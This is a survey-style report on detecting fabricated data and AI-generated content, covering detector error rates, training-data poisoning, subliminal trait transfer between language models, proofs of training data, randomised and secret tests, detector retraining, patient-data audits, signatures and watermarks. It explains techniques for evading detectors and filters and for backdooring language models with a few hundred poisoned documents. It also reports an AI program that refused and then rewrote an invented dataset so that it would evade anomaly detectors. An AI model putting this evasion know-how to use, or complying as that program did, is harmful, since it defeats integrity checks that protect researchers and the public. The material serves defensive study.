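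Auditors can also run a text detector on the training data and correct the flagged share for the detector's errors, as in the journal example. If a detector with an FPR of 1% flags 10% of documents, the corrected share is about 10% at a TPR of 0.90, but 31% if newer models or a humanizer have lowered the TPR to 0.30. Testing more documents doesn't show which TPR is right. The auditor has to measure it on text like the machine-made text in the dataset, but often doesn't know what produced that text.

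### Corrupted reference samples

Planted examples can weaken the detection test itself, because the test needs authentic data for comparison and an adversary may be able to supply some of it. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) extends the pair's source identification game to this case. The defender knows the authentic source only through a reference sample, and knows what share of the sample may be fake but not which values.

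In the earlier example, 70% of authentic entries and 50% of the forger's were "yes", so the forger had to change 20% of the entries in a file to escape detection. Now suppose the forger also adds enough fake "no" entries to make up 10% of the reference sample, which lowers its share of "yes" from 70% to 63%. The defender cannot tell whether the fake entries were "no", in which case the authentic share is 70%, or "yes", in which case it is 59%. To avoid flagging authentic data, the defender has to accept any share from 59% to 70%, so the forger only needs to raise the file's share from 50% to 59%.

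Replacing authentic reference values is more effective than adding fake ones, because it also removes correct information. The table shows how much of the file the forger must still change in each case, when both players have long sequences:

| Fake share of the reference sample | Fake values added | Authentic values replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% |
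| 17% | 0% | 0% |

Barni and Tondi define the blinding corruption level as the point at which the forger no longer has to change anything. It is 10% for replacement in this example and about 17% for addition. Each increase in corruption up to that level enlarges the set of fakes the defender has to accept. Sources that resemble the authentic one become undetectable first. Developers who train text detectors on recent web pages face a similar problem, since some pages they label as human may be machine-made. Older text of known origin is a safer reference, although human writing has changed since.

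### Planted examples that pass filters

Poisoning means planting examples in training data to make the resulting model misbehave. A common defence is to remove unusual examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), designed examples to pass such filters. They made the examples resemble one another, so that none looked isolated, and kept them within the limits that the filters allowed. When these examples made up 3% of the data, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier rose from 12% to 29%. The same filters stopped earlier attacks that were not designed with filtering in mind.

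Those classifiers were much simpler than today's language models, but poisoning a language model may take an even smaller share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The same number was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The study did not test how well documents adapted to evade a filter would get past one.

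Such small numbers of poisoned documents are a problem even for a good filter. If someone hides 250 of them among 250 million documents, a filter that catches them all with a false positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 250,000 authentic documents, so only about one flagged document in 1,000 is harmful. A developer can delete everything the filter flags, because losing 0.1% of the clean data does little harm. An auditor who wants to prove that someone poisoned the data would have to examine the flagged documents further.

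Some harmful data may contain nothing that a reader would recognise as harmful. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a language model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on these sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and over 60% afterwards. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that had learned to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a copy of the original model trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions.

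The effect arose from ordinary training on another model's output, without anyone tuning these sequences to pass a filter, and it generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that when the starting weights are the same, a small training step on the first model's outputs moves the second model towards the first, whatever the outputs are about. The sequences must still differ statistically from those of a model without the trait, or the second model could not have learned the trait from them. An auditor who had both the model with the trait and the one without it could look for that difference, but an auditor who reads the data for harmful content will not see it. For this kind of data, knowing which model generated it may be more useful than knowing what it contains.

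### Proof of training data

All searches of training data assume that the developer has supplied the right data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose protocols for checking this. The developer supplies a transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines as the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, or copies of the model's weights saved during training. The verifier then checks that the transcript could have produced the finished model:

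1. The last checkpoint must match the weights of the model under audit.
2. The model's errors on different batches of data must fit the claimed order of training. This is possible because a model does unusually well for a while on data that it has just seen.
3. The verifier repeats selected segments of the training, including some chosen at random. The resulting weights must be close to those in the transcript.

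*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes a developer who trains on private data before training on the trust's. To rule this out, the verifier uses a statistical test to check whether the starting weights, saved as the first checkpoint, are random.

Repeating the whole training run would be a stronger check, but it would take about as much compute as the original. Repeating only some segments makes small additions hard to catch. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments, and the verifier repeats 20 chosen at random. If the developer used hidden data in 100 segments, the verifier has about an 88% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the hidden data are all in one segment, the chance is 2%. The second check may point the verifier to a suspicious segment, but a few planted examples might not change its result enough to do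 so.

The third check also needs some tolerance, because repeating the same training on different hardware can give slightly different weights. A developer could hide data whose effect is smaller than this tolerance. Choi and colleagues report that their combined protocol catches all the attacks then known from earlier research on such proofs but, as with the image detectors, this doesn't establish what a developer could do by adapting to the protocol.

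A valid training transcript shows which data the developer used, but not whether those data are acceptable. Heavily rephrased benchmark questions would pass every check on the transcript, because the developer did train on them. The auditor still has to search the data, but can do so with the comparison that recognised over 97% of ordinary rephrasings, which an auditor with access only to the model could not run.

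The verifier also needs access to data and weights that developers consider trade secrets. Encryption doesn't fully solve this, because under the proposed protocol the verifier has to decrypt the weights to repeat the training. An outside auditor is therefore unlikely to get a transcript unless a contract or a regulator requires one.

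## Secrecy, randomisation and retraining as defences

A forger has to learn something about a test before tuning a generator to pass it. An auditor can therefore try to keep the test secret, choose at random which tests to run, or retrain the test once forgers have adapted to it.

### Whether to publish a test

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, describe the basic conflict: the more people can use a detector, the more easily someone can get around it. After workshops with ten people from news organisations, technology companies, research and human rights work, they distinguished five levels of exposure:

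| What the developer releases | What a forger can do |
|---|---|
| The trained detector | Run it privately and remove the traces it looks for |
| Unlimited queries | Submit variations until one passes |
| The design, without the trained detector | Rebuild it, given enough data and skill |
| Limited queries for approved users | Steal or borrow someone's login |
| Nothing | Use types of fake that the detector was not trained on |

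The main argument for restricting access to a detector is that it keeps the detector from people who could not rebuild it. Leibowicz and colleagues give the example of a researcher who publishes a generator that defeats every public detector. A student adds the code to a free video editor, and propagandists and school bullies can then evade detection without technical skill. Withholding the trained detectors would make this less likely, though a state intelligence service could still steal or recreate them. Restricting access does little to protect an arithmetic test such as GRIM.

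One argument for openness is that outsiders can find errors. Because developers had published their defences, Carlini, Wagner and Tramèr could show that many of them failed. By contrast, outsiders cannot check Prolific's survey detector. Openness also lets an accused author respond. An author whose data have suspicious last digits may be able to show that a unit conversion caused the pattern, but only if the examiner says which test the data failed.

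Secrets can also leak without the auditor noticing, and everyone who shares a detector adds to the risk. Secrecy also doesn't make a weak detector more accurate. In a 2020 deepfake contest funded by Facebook, the entry that did best on the company's own test videos was about 83% accurate on them but only 57% accurate on videos from real users. The entry that did best on the users' videos was 65% accurate, although nobody had made those videos to evade detection.

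Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a few trusted organisations share the strongest detectors and a wider group gets monitored access to weaker ones. Publishers already disclose the names of some tools. Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) describes ImageTwin and Proofig, which compare a paper's images with millions of published ones. It gives no error rates. The image specialist Elisabeth Bik, who uses both tools, says in the article that they sometimes flag low-contrast images from older papers and often miss AI-generated ones. Published error rates also appear scarce for screening against paper mills, which sell fabricated papers. A publisher could release such rates, measured on both unadapted and adapted fakes, without releasing the test.

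### A public method with a secret selection

Cryptographers usually publish an encryption method and keep only the key secret. An auditor can similarly publish a list of tests but keep secret which ones will be run on a given file.

Suppose there are 20 public tests, and a forger has tuned a generator to pass 12 of them. After receiving the file, the auditor draws five tests at random. Of the 15,504 possible draws, 792 contain only tests from the forger's 12, so the forger avoids the other eight tests 5.1% of the time. If the auditor always ran the same five tests and the forger knew which, the forger would only need to tune the generator to those five.

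An untuned test may still miss a fake. If each untuned test flags half of the fakes, independently of the others, and the tuned tests flag none, the five tests together have a TPR of 0.69. The TPR is lower if tuning against 12 tests also defeats some of the other eight (transfer), or if the untuned tests' results are correlated. The table's last row shows the case where all eight untuned tests respond to the same trace and flag the same fakes. The likelihood ratios assume that each test has an FPR of 1% and that false positives are independent.

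| Effect of tuning | Draws with no effective test | TPR | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeats only the 12 tests | 5.1% | 0.69 | 14 |
| Also defeats 4 of the other 8 | 28% | 0.43 | 9 |
| Also defeats 6 of the other 8 | 55% | 0.24 | 5 |
| Defeats only the 12, but the other 8 flag the same fakes | 5.1% | 0.47 | 10 |

Evasion can transfer strongly between detectors. StealthRL defeated Binoculars without training against it. *RAID* tuned its images against seven varied detectors at once so that they would also fool unseen ones. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that one set of altered images made three detectors unreliable because all three relied on the same principle. Random selection among tests therefore needs tests that measure different traces.

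The combined FPR also rises with the number of tests. If a file counts as suspect when it fails any of five tests, each with an FPR of 1%, the auditor will flag 4.9% of authentic files. Lowering this to 1% requires an FPR of about 0.2% for each test, and the auditor would miss more fakes at these stricter thresholds. The auditor could run all 20 tests and catch nearly every fake in the first row, but would flag 18% of authentic files, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 5.5.

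Random selection gives a forger another chance with each new draw. A file that fails four of the 20 tests passes 28% of the time, so if each journal draws separately, the file needs an average of 3.6 submissions to pass. Journals can prevent this only by sharing their results.

An accused author might suspect that the auditor picked the tests after seeing which ones the file failed. The auditor can rule this out by publishing a hash of the selection beforehand. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from the selection but no one can feasibly reverse. The hashed data must include a long random number, since a forger could otherwise hash all 15,504 possible selections and find the match. The auditor later reveals the selection and the number, and the author checks them against the hash. Revealing a selection does no harm if the auditor draws a new one for the next file.

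### Random features and separate detectors

Image forensics researchers have tested a finer version of this idea, keeping secret which measurements a single detector uses. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi, Barni and colleagues trained detectors for two manipulations, contrast enhancement and a smoothing method called median filtering. The detectors that used all 686 features, which describe how neighbouring pixels differ, made no errors on the 600 test images, but an attack designed against them succeeded every time.

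Chen and colleagues then trained detectors on 20 randomly chosen features and ran them on the attacked images. The true positive rate rose from zero to between 0.45 and 0.64 for contrast enhancement, depending on the strength of the attack, and to between 0.41 and 0.71 for median filtering. Without an attack, these detectors missed at most 1.3% of manipulated images and had almost no false positives.

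The defence works because the attack changes an image just enough to cross the full detector's threshold. A detector that uses fewer features picks up only part of that change, which may be too small or in the wrong direction to cross its threshold. In the simplest theoretical case, where the features are independent, an attack on the full set defeats a single-feature detector only about half the time.

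An attacker who knows about the random selection may do better. Chen and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who targeted the average of 50 or 100 detectors, each with its own random features. This attack was about as effective as attacking the full detector, so the defence kept most of its benefit. They left other strategies for later work and assumed that the attacker could not query the real detector.

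*Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to features learned by neural networks. The table compares a retrained detector that uses all 1,728 features from one network with detectors that use ten of them chosen at random. For each manipulation, it shows the attack that worked best against the detector using all the features.

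| Manipulation | TPR under attack, all features | TPR under attack, ten features | Accuracy without attack, all features | Accuracy without attack, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.01 | 0.56 | 98% | 95% |
| Median filtering | 0.04 | 0.45 | 99% | 93% |
| Contrast enhancement | 0.35 | 0.79 | 81% | 78% |

Retraining the detector on a different subset of the data was sometimes enough to stop attacks from transferring, without random feature selection. Two other attacks on contrast detection had fooled the original network almost every time, but the retrained detector caught over 90% of the same images when it used all its features. However, the attacker in these experiments did not know about the defence, so the results show only how well random features stop transfer.

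An auditor can also divide features among several detectors instead of choosing them at random. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) did this for synthetic images in *D4*. They found that about 6% of an image's frequency components were enough for good detection, so they split the components among four detectors without overlap. They also trained each detector on attacked images. A forger then has to find a change that works on several separate sets of components at once. According to their analysis, if one alarm is enough to flag an image, using n equally robust detectors reduces the number of independent directions in which an attack can succeed by a factor of n.

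Hooda and colleagues ran six attacks, each with up to 50,000 queries per image, which they estimated would cost $50 to $75 on a commercial service. The most successful attack got 28% of images past D4. Each of the other detectors they compared missed more than 90% of images under at least one attack. One of these, an earlier combination of three networks with different designs, missed every image under five of the six attacks. A likely explanation, based on earlier research, is that networks with different designs can still learn to rely on the same features.

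The 28% figure comes from tests on only 100 images, with one attack used at a time. A forger who tried all six attacks might get up to 49% through, if each attack worked on different images. D4 also did worse on unattacked images than a single detector using all the frequencies. Its average precision, a measure of how reliably a detector ranks fakes above authentic images, was 93%, compared with 98% for the single detector. On images from an older type of generator that was not in its training data, D4's average precision was as low as 59%. Hooda and colleagues did not test D4 against a forger with access to its internals.

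### What each verdict gives away

A forger can still learn from the verdicts that secret selections and private detectors produce. Leibowicz and colleagues rank an auditor's possible responses by how much they reveal. Immediately removing or labelling a fake reveals the most. A delayed response reveals less, especially if it does not identify the item that caused it. Publishing only the total number of fakes reveals almost nothing about any one file, but leaves the fakes in circulation.

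If the auditor keeps the same five of 20 tests for every file, each verdict helps the forger identify them. In principle, 14 yes-or-no verdicts are enough to distinguish all 15,504 possible selections, and a forger who can make files that each fail only one test needs at most 20 verdicts. The auditor should therefore randomly select five tests again for each file and should not say which test a file failed until the decision is final.

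Limits on queries do little for a test with a TPR of 0.90, since ten attempts are usually enough to evade it. They help more when the test is stronger. The table gives the chance that at least one of a forger's attempts passes, assuming that the attempts are independent:

| TPR | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 63% | above 99% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

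A forger with 100 accounts gets 100 times the limit, so the auditor has to apply the limit per person instead of per account. The attempts in the table are blind, so a forger who uses each answer to choose the next attempt may need fewer.

Coarse answers slow this learning. Ten yes-or-no verdicts can form 1,024 sequences, so a forger following a fixed plan can end up with at most 1,024 different files. Ten scores to three decimal places could form about 10³⁰ sequences. But hiding the score is not enough if the forger can make many queries. The attacks on D4 needed only verdicts, and the most successful of them evaded the other detectors on over 80% of images within 20,000 queries.

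The auditor can also randomise verdicts near the threshold. Chen and colleagues point out that this only increases the attacker's effort and makes the detector less accurate on ordinary images. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) combines detectors trained on different features and makes their answers less predictable, but it also acknowledges a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

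### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have a related problem when they check many ideas against the same data. An analyst usually develops a hypothesis on training data and checks it on a holdout, a separate sample. If the analyst keeps revising the hypothesis in response to the holdout's results, it may eventually fit the accidents of that sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout to prevent this. The analyst never sees the holdout and submits each question to the procedure, which works as follows:

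1. It calculates the requested average on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, to which it has added random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A holdout of n items can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) limits the answers further, to yes or no.

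Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler version that answers yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of failures. With up to three failures in 1,000 questions, there are about 167 million possible sequences of answers. If the probability that the holdout misleads the analyst is at most one in ten billion for any question fixed in advance, then for a question chosen after seeing earlier answers it is at most 167 million times that, or about 1.7%.

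When a developer repeatedly uses the same authentic files to choose between versions of a detector, a reusable holdout prevents them from choosing one whose low FPR is an accident of those files. It does not protect against a forger who finds a way to pass the test on every sample, because the holdout would correctly show that the fakes pass. The guarantee also assumes that the items are independent draws from one unchanging source, whereas an adapting forger keeps changing the source.

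### Retraining on adapted fakes

When forgers have adapted to a trained detector, its developer can use their output to improve it:

1. Collect adapted fakes, or make them by tuning a generator against the current detector.
2. Add them to the training data, labelled as fake, along with new authentic items of similar kinds.
3. Retrain the detector and set its threshold again on separate authentic items.
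4. Measure the TPR on old fakes, on the known adaptations and on adaptations left out of training.
5. Adapt a generator to the retrained detector and measure again.

A developer who stops before step 5 knows only that the detector catches earlier fakes. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) builds the repetition into training by updating an attacker and a text detector together. In one benchmark's 32-example setting, the detector was 99.5% accurate, compared with 86.1% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. With 64 examples, the gap narrowed to 99.8% versus 99.4%. These results don't show how well the detector, once trained, would do against a new attacker.

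Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, tested a retrained detector against new adaptations. They had four recent language models write 1,320 texts, some of them disguised with methods that had done well in the 2025 contest. They then trained a RoBERTa detector on these texts and on human writing. They measured the fool rate, which runs from 0 when the detector recognises the texts as machine-written to 1 when it accepts them as human.

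The winning method from 2025 had a fool rate of between 0.57 and 0.99, depending on the language model, against a detector trained only on the contest's standard data. After retraining, the rate was 0.025 or lower for all four models. Retraining also worked against a close relative of the known adaptations, since a detector trained on related methods, but not on this one, had a fool rate of 0.015 for Claude Opus.

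The detector did much worse against a style of writing far from anything in its training data. Texts by Claude Opus on 20 new topics had a fool rate of 0.798. Galat and Rizoiu predicted that adding about 1,000 passages of human writing in a similar style would bring this down to 0.20 or less, but it rose to 0.846. The detector may have learned to treat the style itself as a sign of human authorship, because all the added examples were human. They did not report retraining on fakes in the new style, which step 2 requires.

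Three detectors without this retraining had an average fool rate of only 0.19 on the texts that had fooled the retrained detector, but 0.93 on another style that the retrained detector caught every time. A developer who replaces an old detector may therefore miss fakes that the old one would have caught. Running both would catch more fakes but raise the combined FPR. Galat and Rizoiu's entries took the top five places in the 2026 contest, so the new styles also worked on detectors that the pair had not trained.

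Other studies also report that gains are often specific to the adaptation used in training. *GradEscape* (2025) found that retraining on more than 100 evasive texts reduced evasion considerably, but that the benefit did not transfer well between evasion systems. Ranganath and Ramesh make the same point about paraphrasing, since a text can be paraphrased in many ways.

Retraining can damage image detectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, used standard methods to train several detectors on attacked images. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, even on unaltered images. The same kind of training did not cause this collapse when the task was to tell dogs from cats. In their tests, the retrained detectors no longer represented real and fake images differently, perhaps because the traces of synthesis are so faint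 that a network trained to ignore small changes ignores them too.

Some detection methods remain at least partly effective under attack. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) trained a general-purpose image network to give attacked images nearly the same internal representation as the originals. Its detector did much better on attacked images and lost little accuracy on unaltered ones. In *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026), a detector trained on degraded images still recognised about half of a model's images under the stronger attack by an adversary who knew the method.

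Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose adding two checks to an unmodified detector. The first reverses the verdict when the detector is unusually confident or unusually uncertain. The second blurs, crops or flips the image at random and reverses the verdict if the detector's output changes too much. This second check resembles the noise test that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to a TPR of zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed their own adaptive attacks, but an independent team might find stronger ones.

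### False positives and maintenance

Adapted fakes resemble authentic items more closely than unadapted fakes do, so catching them can mean flagging more honest people. Suppose authentic scores are normally distributed, and unadapted fakes score three standard deviations higher on average. At an FPR of 1%, the detector catches 75% of unadapted fakes. If adaptation reduces the gap to one standard deviation, it catches only 9% of adapted ones. Unless retraining finds a new difference, the developer can raise the TPR to 50% only by lowering the threshold until the FPR is 16%. A fake is then about three times as likely to be flagged as an authentic item.

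The benefit of retraining also depends on how quickly forgers respond. Suppose a developer updates a detector every 13 weeks, and its TPR is 0.90 after each update but 0.05 once forgers have adapted. The average TPR is 0.31 if adaptation takes four weeks and 0.12 if it takes one. Training one of AuthorMist's paraphrasing models took about two hours, whereas a developer has to collect new fakes, check the labels, reset the threshold and repeat the evaluation.

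Some developers accept that they will always have to update their detectors. Haihong E, whose team builds image detectors used by Chinese universities and publishers, told Times Higher Education that the team continuously collects new AI-generated fraud cases and regularly updates its models. *DACTYL* (2025) reports that Pangram retrains its text detector, which clearly outperformed the other ready-made detectors on DACTYL's test set, on examples that confuse it. The paper compares this work to the long contest between social media platforms and bots, and argues that a detector can be useful even if it doesn't last forever.

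Frequent updates make verdicts harder to compare, since a file may pass one version of a detector and fail the next. An auditor should record which version produced each verdict and its FPR. A journal that keeps its submissions can also run each new version on old files, which forgers can no longer change. Each rescan raises the combined FPR, so a flag on a file that passed ten earlier versions justifies asking for the underlying records but does not establish fraud.

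## Raw records, signed provenance and watermarks

The tests described so far check whether data look authentic, and a forger can often tune a generator until its output passes. In *How Culture, Incentives, and AI Challenge Scientific Integrity*, Harvard professor Isaac Kohane describes doing this with an invented dataset in which heavily cited academics had more papers withdrawn. An AI program found several anomalies in the dataset. When Kohane asked the program for a version that would evade detection, it at first refused but then complied, and the anomaly detectors found nothing wrong with the new version. Mount Sinai's report on a talk by Kohane says that the data evaded most detectors. Neither account names the detectors, and a true positive rate can't be estimated from one dataset.

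An examiner can instead ask for evidence that is easy for an honest researcher to provide but hard to forge. Someone who really treated 200 patients already has appointment records, instrument files and perhaps blood samples, all of which a forger would have to fake.

### Patient data at *Anaesthesia*

John Carlisle, who developed the screening method for baseline tables, began asking for patients' records as an editor of *Anaesthesia*. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He judged that 67 of these trials (44%) contained false data, compared with 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2%). He called a trial a "zombie" when he thought its false data would have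 led to retraction if discovered after publication.

| Trials | Number | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patient data | 373 | 2% | 1% |
| Patient data, before March 2019 | 16 | 50% | 31% |
| Patient data, after March 2019, seven countries | 108 | 44% | 31% |
| Patient data, after March 2019, other countries | 29 | 41% | 3% |

The last three rows follow Carlisle's breakdown by country, which contains one more trial with false data than his total.

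Before March 2019, Carlisle requested data only when something looked wrong, such as copied text or implausible results. He then began routinely requesting data from authors in seven countries that submitted many manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. According to *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024), the journal also requested data for every trial it had provisionally accepted, which probably accounts for most of the 29 spreadsheets from other countries.

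Most requests were routine, so suspicion about particular trials doesn't explain the 44%. But the sample doesn't represent trials in general. False data were about as common in the 29 trials from other countries, though only one of these was a zombie. With so few trials, the true share of zombies among trials from those countries could still be as high as 18%.

Carlisle found false data in only 2% of the trials for which he had no patient data, mostly because a summary reveals so little. If false data were as common in those trials as in the others, he found about one case in 27, or about one in seven if they were a quarter as common. His test on baseline tables would not have helped much, because 84% of the trials with false data had unremarkable tables.

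A typical paper reported about ten baseline means and standard deviations, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured cells by value, plotted columns in their original order and searched for repeated runs. In one trial that the journal had already published, he saw the copied blocks only after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on that file. In another trial, he did not notice repeated sequences until the fourth revision, and the authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

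Carlisle considers his study's main weakness to be that it "records my opinion". Ioannidis (2020), in an editorial on the audit, notes that Carlisle led the work alone. Carlisle knew who had written each trial, and he was less inclined to trust authors who had already submitted a zombie trial. No second examiner judged the same files without this information, so the false-positive rate of his judgements is unknown. Bramley and colleagues re-analysed 209 of the trials but relied on the original investigations, and they also describe the categories as subjective.

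Both categories can include error as well as fraud. False data included incorrect calculations, and the journal published two of the trials with false data after their authors had corrected what the editors thought were unintentional errors. Carlisle classed trials as zombies for incompetence as well as lying. Mo and colleagues make a stronger claim than he did when they describe the 26% of trials he called zombies as containing fabricated data.

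Requesting patient data takes little effort, but reading the files properly takes time. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024), a later study at the same journal, reports that trial authors supplied data on request for 59 of 68 trials (87%). For six trials, the authors found errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request.

The audit is a poor guide to how well checking spreadsheets would expose forgers today. Carlisle often found signs of copying, but a script or language model that generates each row separately doesn't need to copy. The experiment by Taloni, Coco and colleagues showed that a forger can also have a model correct most of the flaws that forensic checks find. Requesting patient data can still catch careless forgers and honest mistakes.

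### Records outside the file

A forger can fill in a spreadsheet with 50 columns almost as easily as one with ten, because the same program can do both. A record that someone else keeps is much harder to fake, since the forger can't write to it and may not know exactly what it contains.

Suppose a forger invented 40 of a trial's 200 patients. An examiner picks ten patients at random and looks for them in the hospital's admission records. The chance that at least one of the ten is invented is about 90%, however realistic the spreadsheet looks. If clerical errors hide 1% of real patients, an honest trial will also fail this check about 10% of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 9. The examiner can then ask the hospital about the missing patient. But spot checks are weak against small manipulations. If the forger invented only four patients, the chance of picking at least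 one is 19%.

Different records cover different parts of a study:

| Record | What a match shows | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or admission list | The patients existed and attended on the stated dates | Whether they received the treatment | Confidential access to names |
| Instrument log | The instrument ran at the stated times | What it measured | Keeping and comparing logs |
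| Stored samples | Physical material exists that a laboratory can test again | Whether the samples came from the stated patients | Storage, consent and repeat tests |
| Site visit | The staff, equipment and paper records exist | Events that nobody recorded | Travel and an inspector's time |

These records help only if the suspect does not control them. In a small trial at one hospital, the same person may keep the recruitment list, run the instrument and hold the key to the freezer. All 35 trials that Bramley and colleagues classed as problematic were single-centre, though the number of centres did not differ significantly between problematic trials and the rest.

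Instrument files contain more detail than the data authors usually publish. For example, authors often publish a powder X-ray diffraction pattern, which shows how a material scatters X-rays, as two columns of angles and intensities. Reeves-McLaren points out that the raw file from a large research facility also records the beam's energy, the detector's calibration, the instrument's geometry and the time. These details must agree with each other and with the instrument's setup that day, which people outside the facility rarely know. Reeves-McLaren argues that this makes such files hard to forge, but reports no experiment in which anyone tried to forge one.

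Software can generate raw files too. Their formats are often public, and a program can write the metadata as well as the measurements. A dishonest researcher who uses the instrument also has authentic files to imitate. Reeves-McLaren found that a language model would write code to manipulate diffraction data in minutes. There appear to be few published tests of whether examiners can recognise generated raw files, so an examiner should compare a raw file with the facility's log before relying on it.

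Storing raw files needs little new technology. Reeves-McLaren recommends giving each paper a folder and each figure a subfolder for its instrument files. Free repositories already accept these files, but someone has to organise them and record the details that make them usable.

### Signing data at the instrument

A digital signature can show that a file has not changed since an instrument produced it. RSNA's report on synthetic X-rays recommends attaching signatures linked to the technologist when the image is captured. Such a system could work as follows:

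1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the instrument and publishes a matching public key.
2. After each measurement, the instrument calculates the file's hash. Changing even one value in the file would change this code.
3. The instrument combines the hash with its secret key to produce a signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one.
4. An outside timestamping service adds the date and signs the hash and date together. It never sees the data.
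5. An examiner later recalculates the hash and checks both signatures with the public keys.

If the checks succeed, a device with that key signed exactly this file, and the file existed by the stated date. Cleaning or converting the data changes the hash, so researchers have to keep the signed original and show how they produced the published table from it.

A valid signature doesn't show that the sample was what the researcher claims. The instrument would also sign a scan of the wrong patient or a measurement of the wrong material. Researchers could also take 20 measurements and submit only the one they like. If the instrument numbers its files consecutively, omitted files leave gaps, but researchers often have honest reasons to discard a measurement.

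A timestamp alone is weaker evidence, because a forger can obtain one for an invented file. Trial registration has the same limitation. It gives a research plan a public date, but Bramley and colleagues found that 94% of the problematic trials had been registered in advance, compared with 93% of the others.

A missing signature is stronger evidence of fakery when more honest researchers can provide one, so a signature requirement becomes more useful as more laboratories adopt it. Suppose 2% of files are fake and 5% of the fakes carry a valid signature because an insider misused an instrument. A missing signature then raises the probability that a file is fake to only 2.7% if 30% of authentic files are signed, but to 28% if 95% are.

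### Dishonest insiders and the cost of signing

Kohane is sceptical of cryptographic records for two reasons. First, recording every stage of research in a form that nobody can alter would require rebuilding the scientific infrastructure at enormous cost. Second, people usually defeat cryptographic systems by exploiting an insider rather than breaking the code, and in science those with a motive to fabricate data are already insiders because they run the studies.

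Signatures can slow down fabrication by insiders, but they can't prevent it. A script can simulate 200 scans in seconds, whereas producing 200 signed scans on a real scanner, at 20 minutes each, would take about 67 hours and require something to scan. If a technologist also has to sign each image, the forger needs that person's help or login. The protection is much weaker for data that no instrument measures, such as patients' reports of pain.

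The cost objection applies mainly to a system that covers every stage of all research. A funder could start with trials that are likely to change medical treatment, or with instruments that already save detailed files. Researchers could also timestamp hashes of their existing files at almost no cost. This would stop anyone from secretly changing the values after seeing the results, though it would not reveal data that were false from the start.

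Kohane accepts that cryptography may help, but puts more hope in routine replication and in rewarding reliable research over novelty. Replication tests the claim itself, so making the data look more realistic doesn't help a forger whose claim is false. However, a replication can fail even when the original research was honest, and one that succeeds doesn't show that the first team collected any data.

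Replication is also slow and uncommon. Reeves-McLaren cites a study of metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, which found that 89% of the reported materials had not been independently remade within 5 to 11 years of publication. *Organic Syntheses*, a chemistry journal that requires independent replication before publication, rejected 7.5% of submissions between 2010 and 2016 because their results could not be reproduced.

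### How a text watermark works

A forger has to counterfeit the signature that marks data as authentic, but can evade a watermark, which marks output as generated, just by removing it or using a generator that doesn't add one.

*LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (Saito, Koike and colleagues, 2026) compares several text watermarks. One of them, KGW, changes how a language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). A secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. KGW then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token before the model chooses.

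Suppose the model is choosing between three words, and the watermark adds 2 to the scores of the green ones. This multiplies their weights by e², or about 7.4, before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%:

| Next word | List | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | Red | 50% | 12% |
| big | Green | 30% | 53% |
| huge | Green | 20% | 35% |

The next choice uses a new division of words into green and red, so "large" may then be green. If one red word has a probability of 99%, as can happen in the middle of a fixed phrase, the watermark lowers it only to 93%. A watermark therefore needs text in which several different words would fit.

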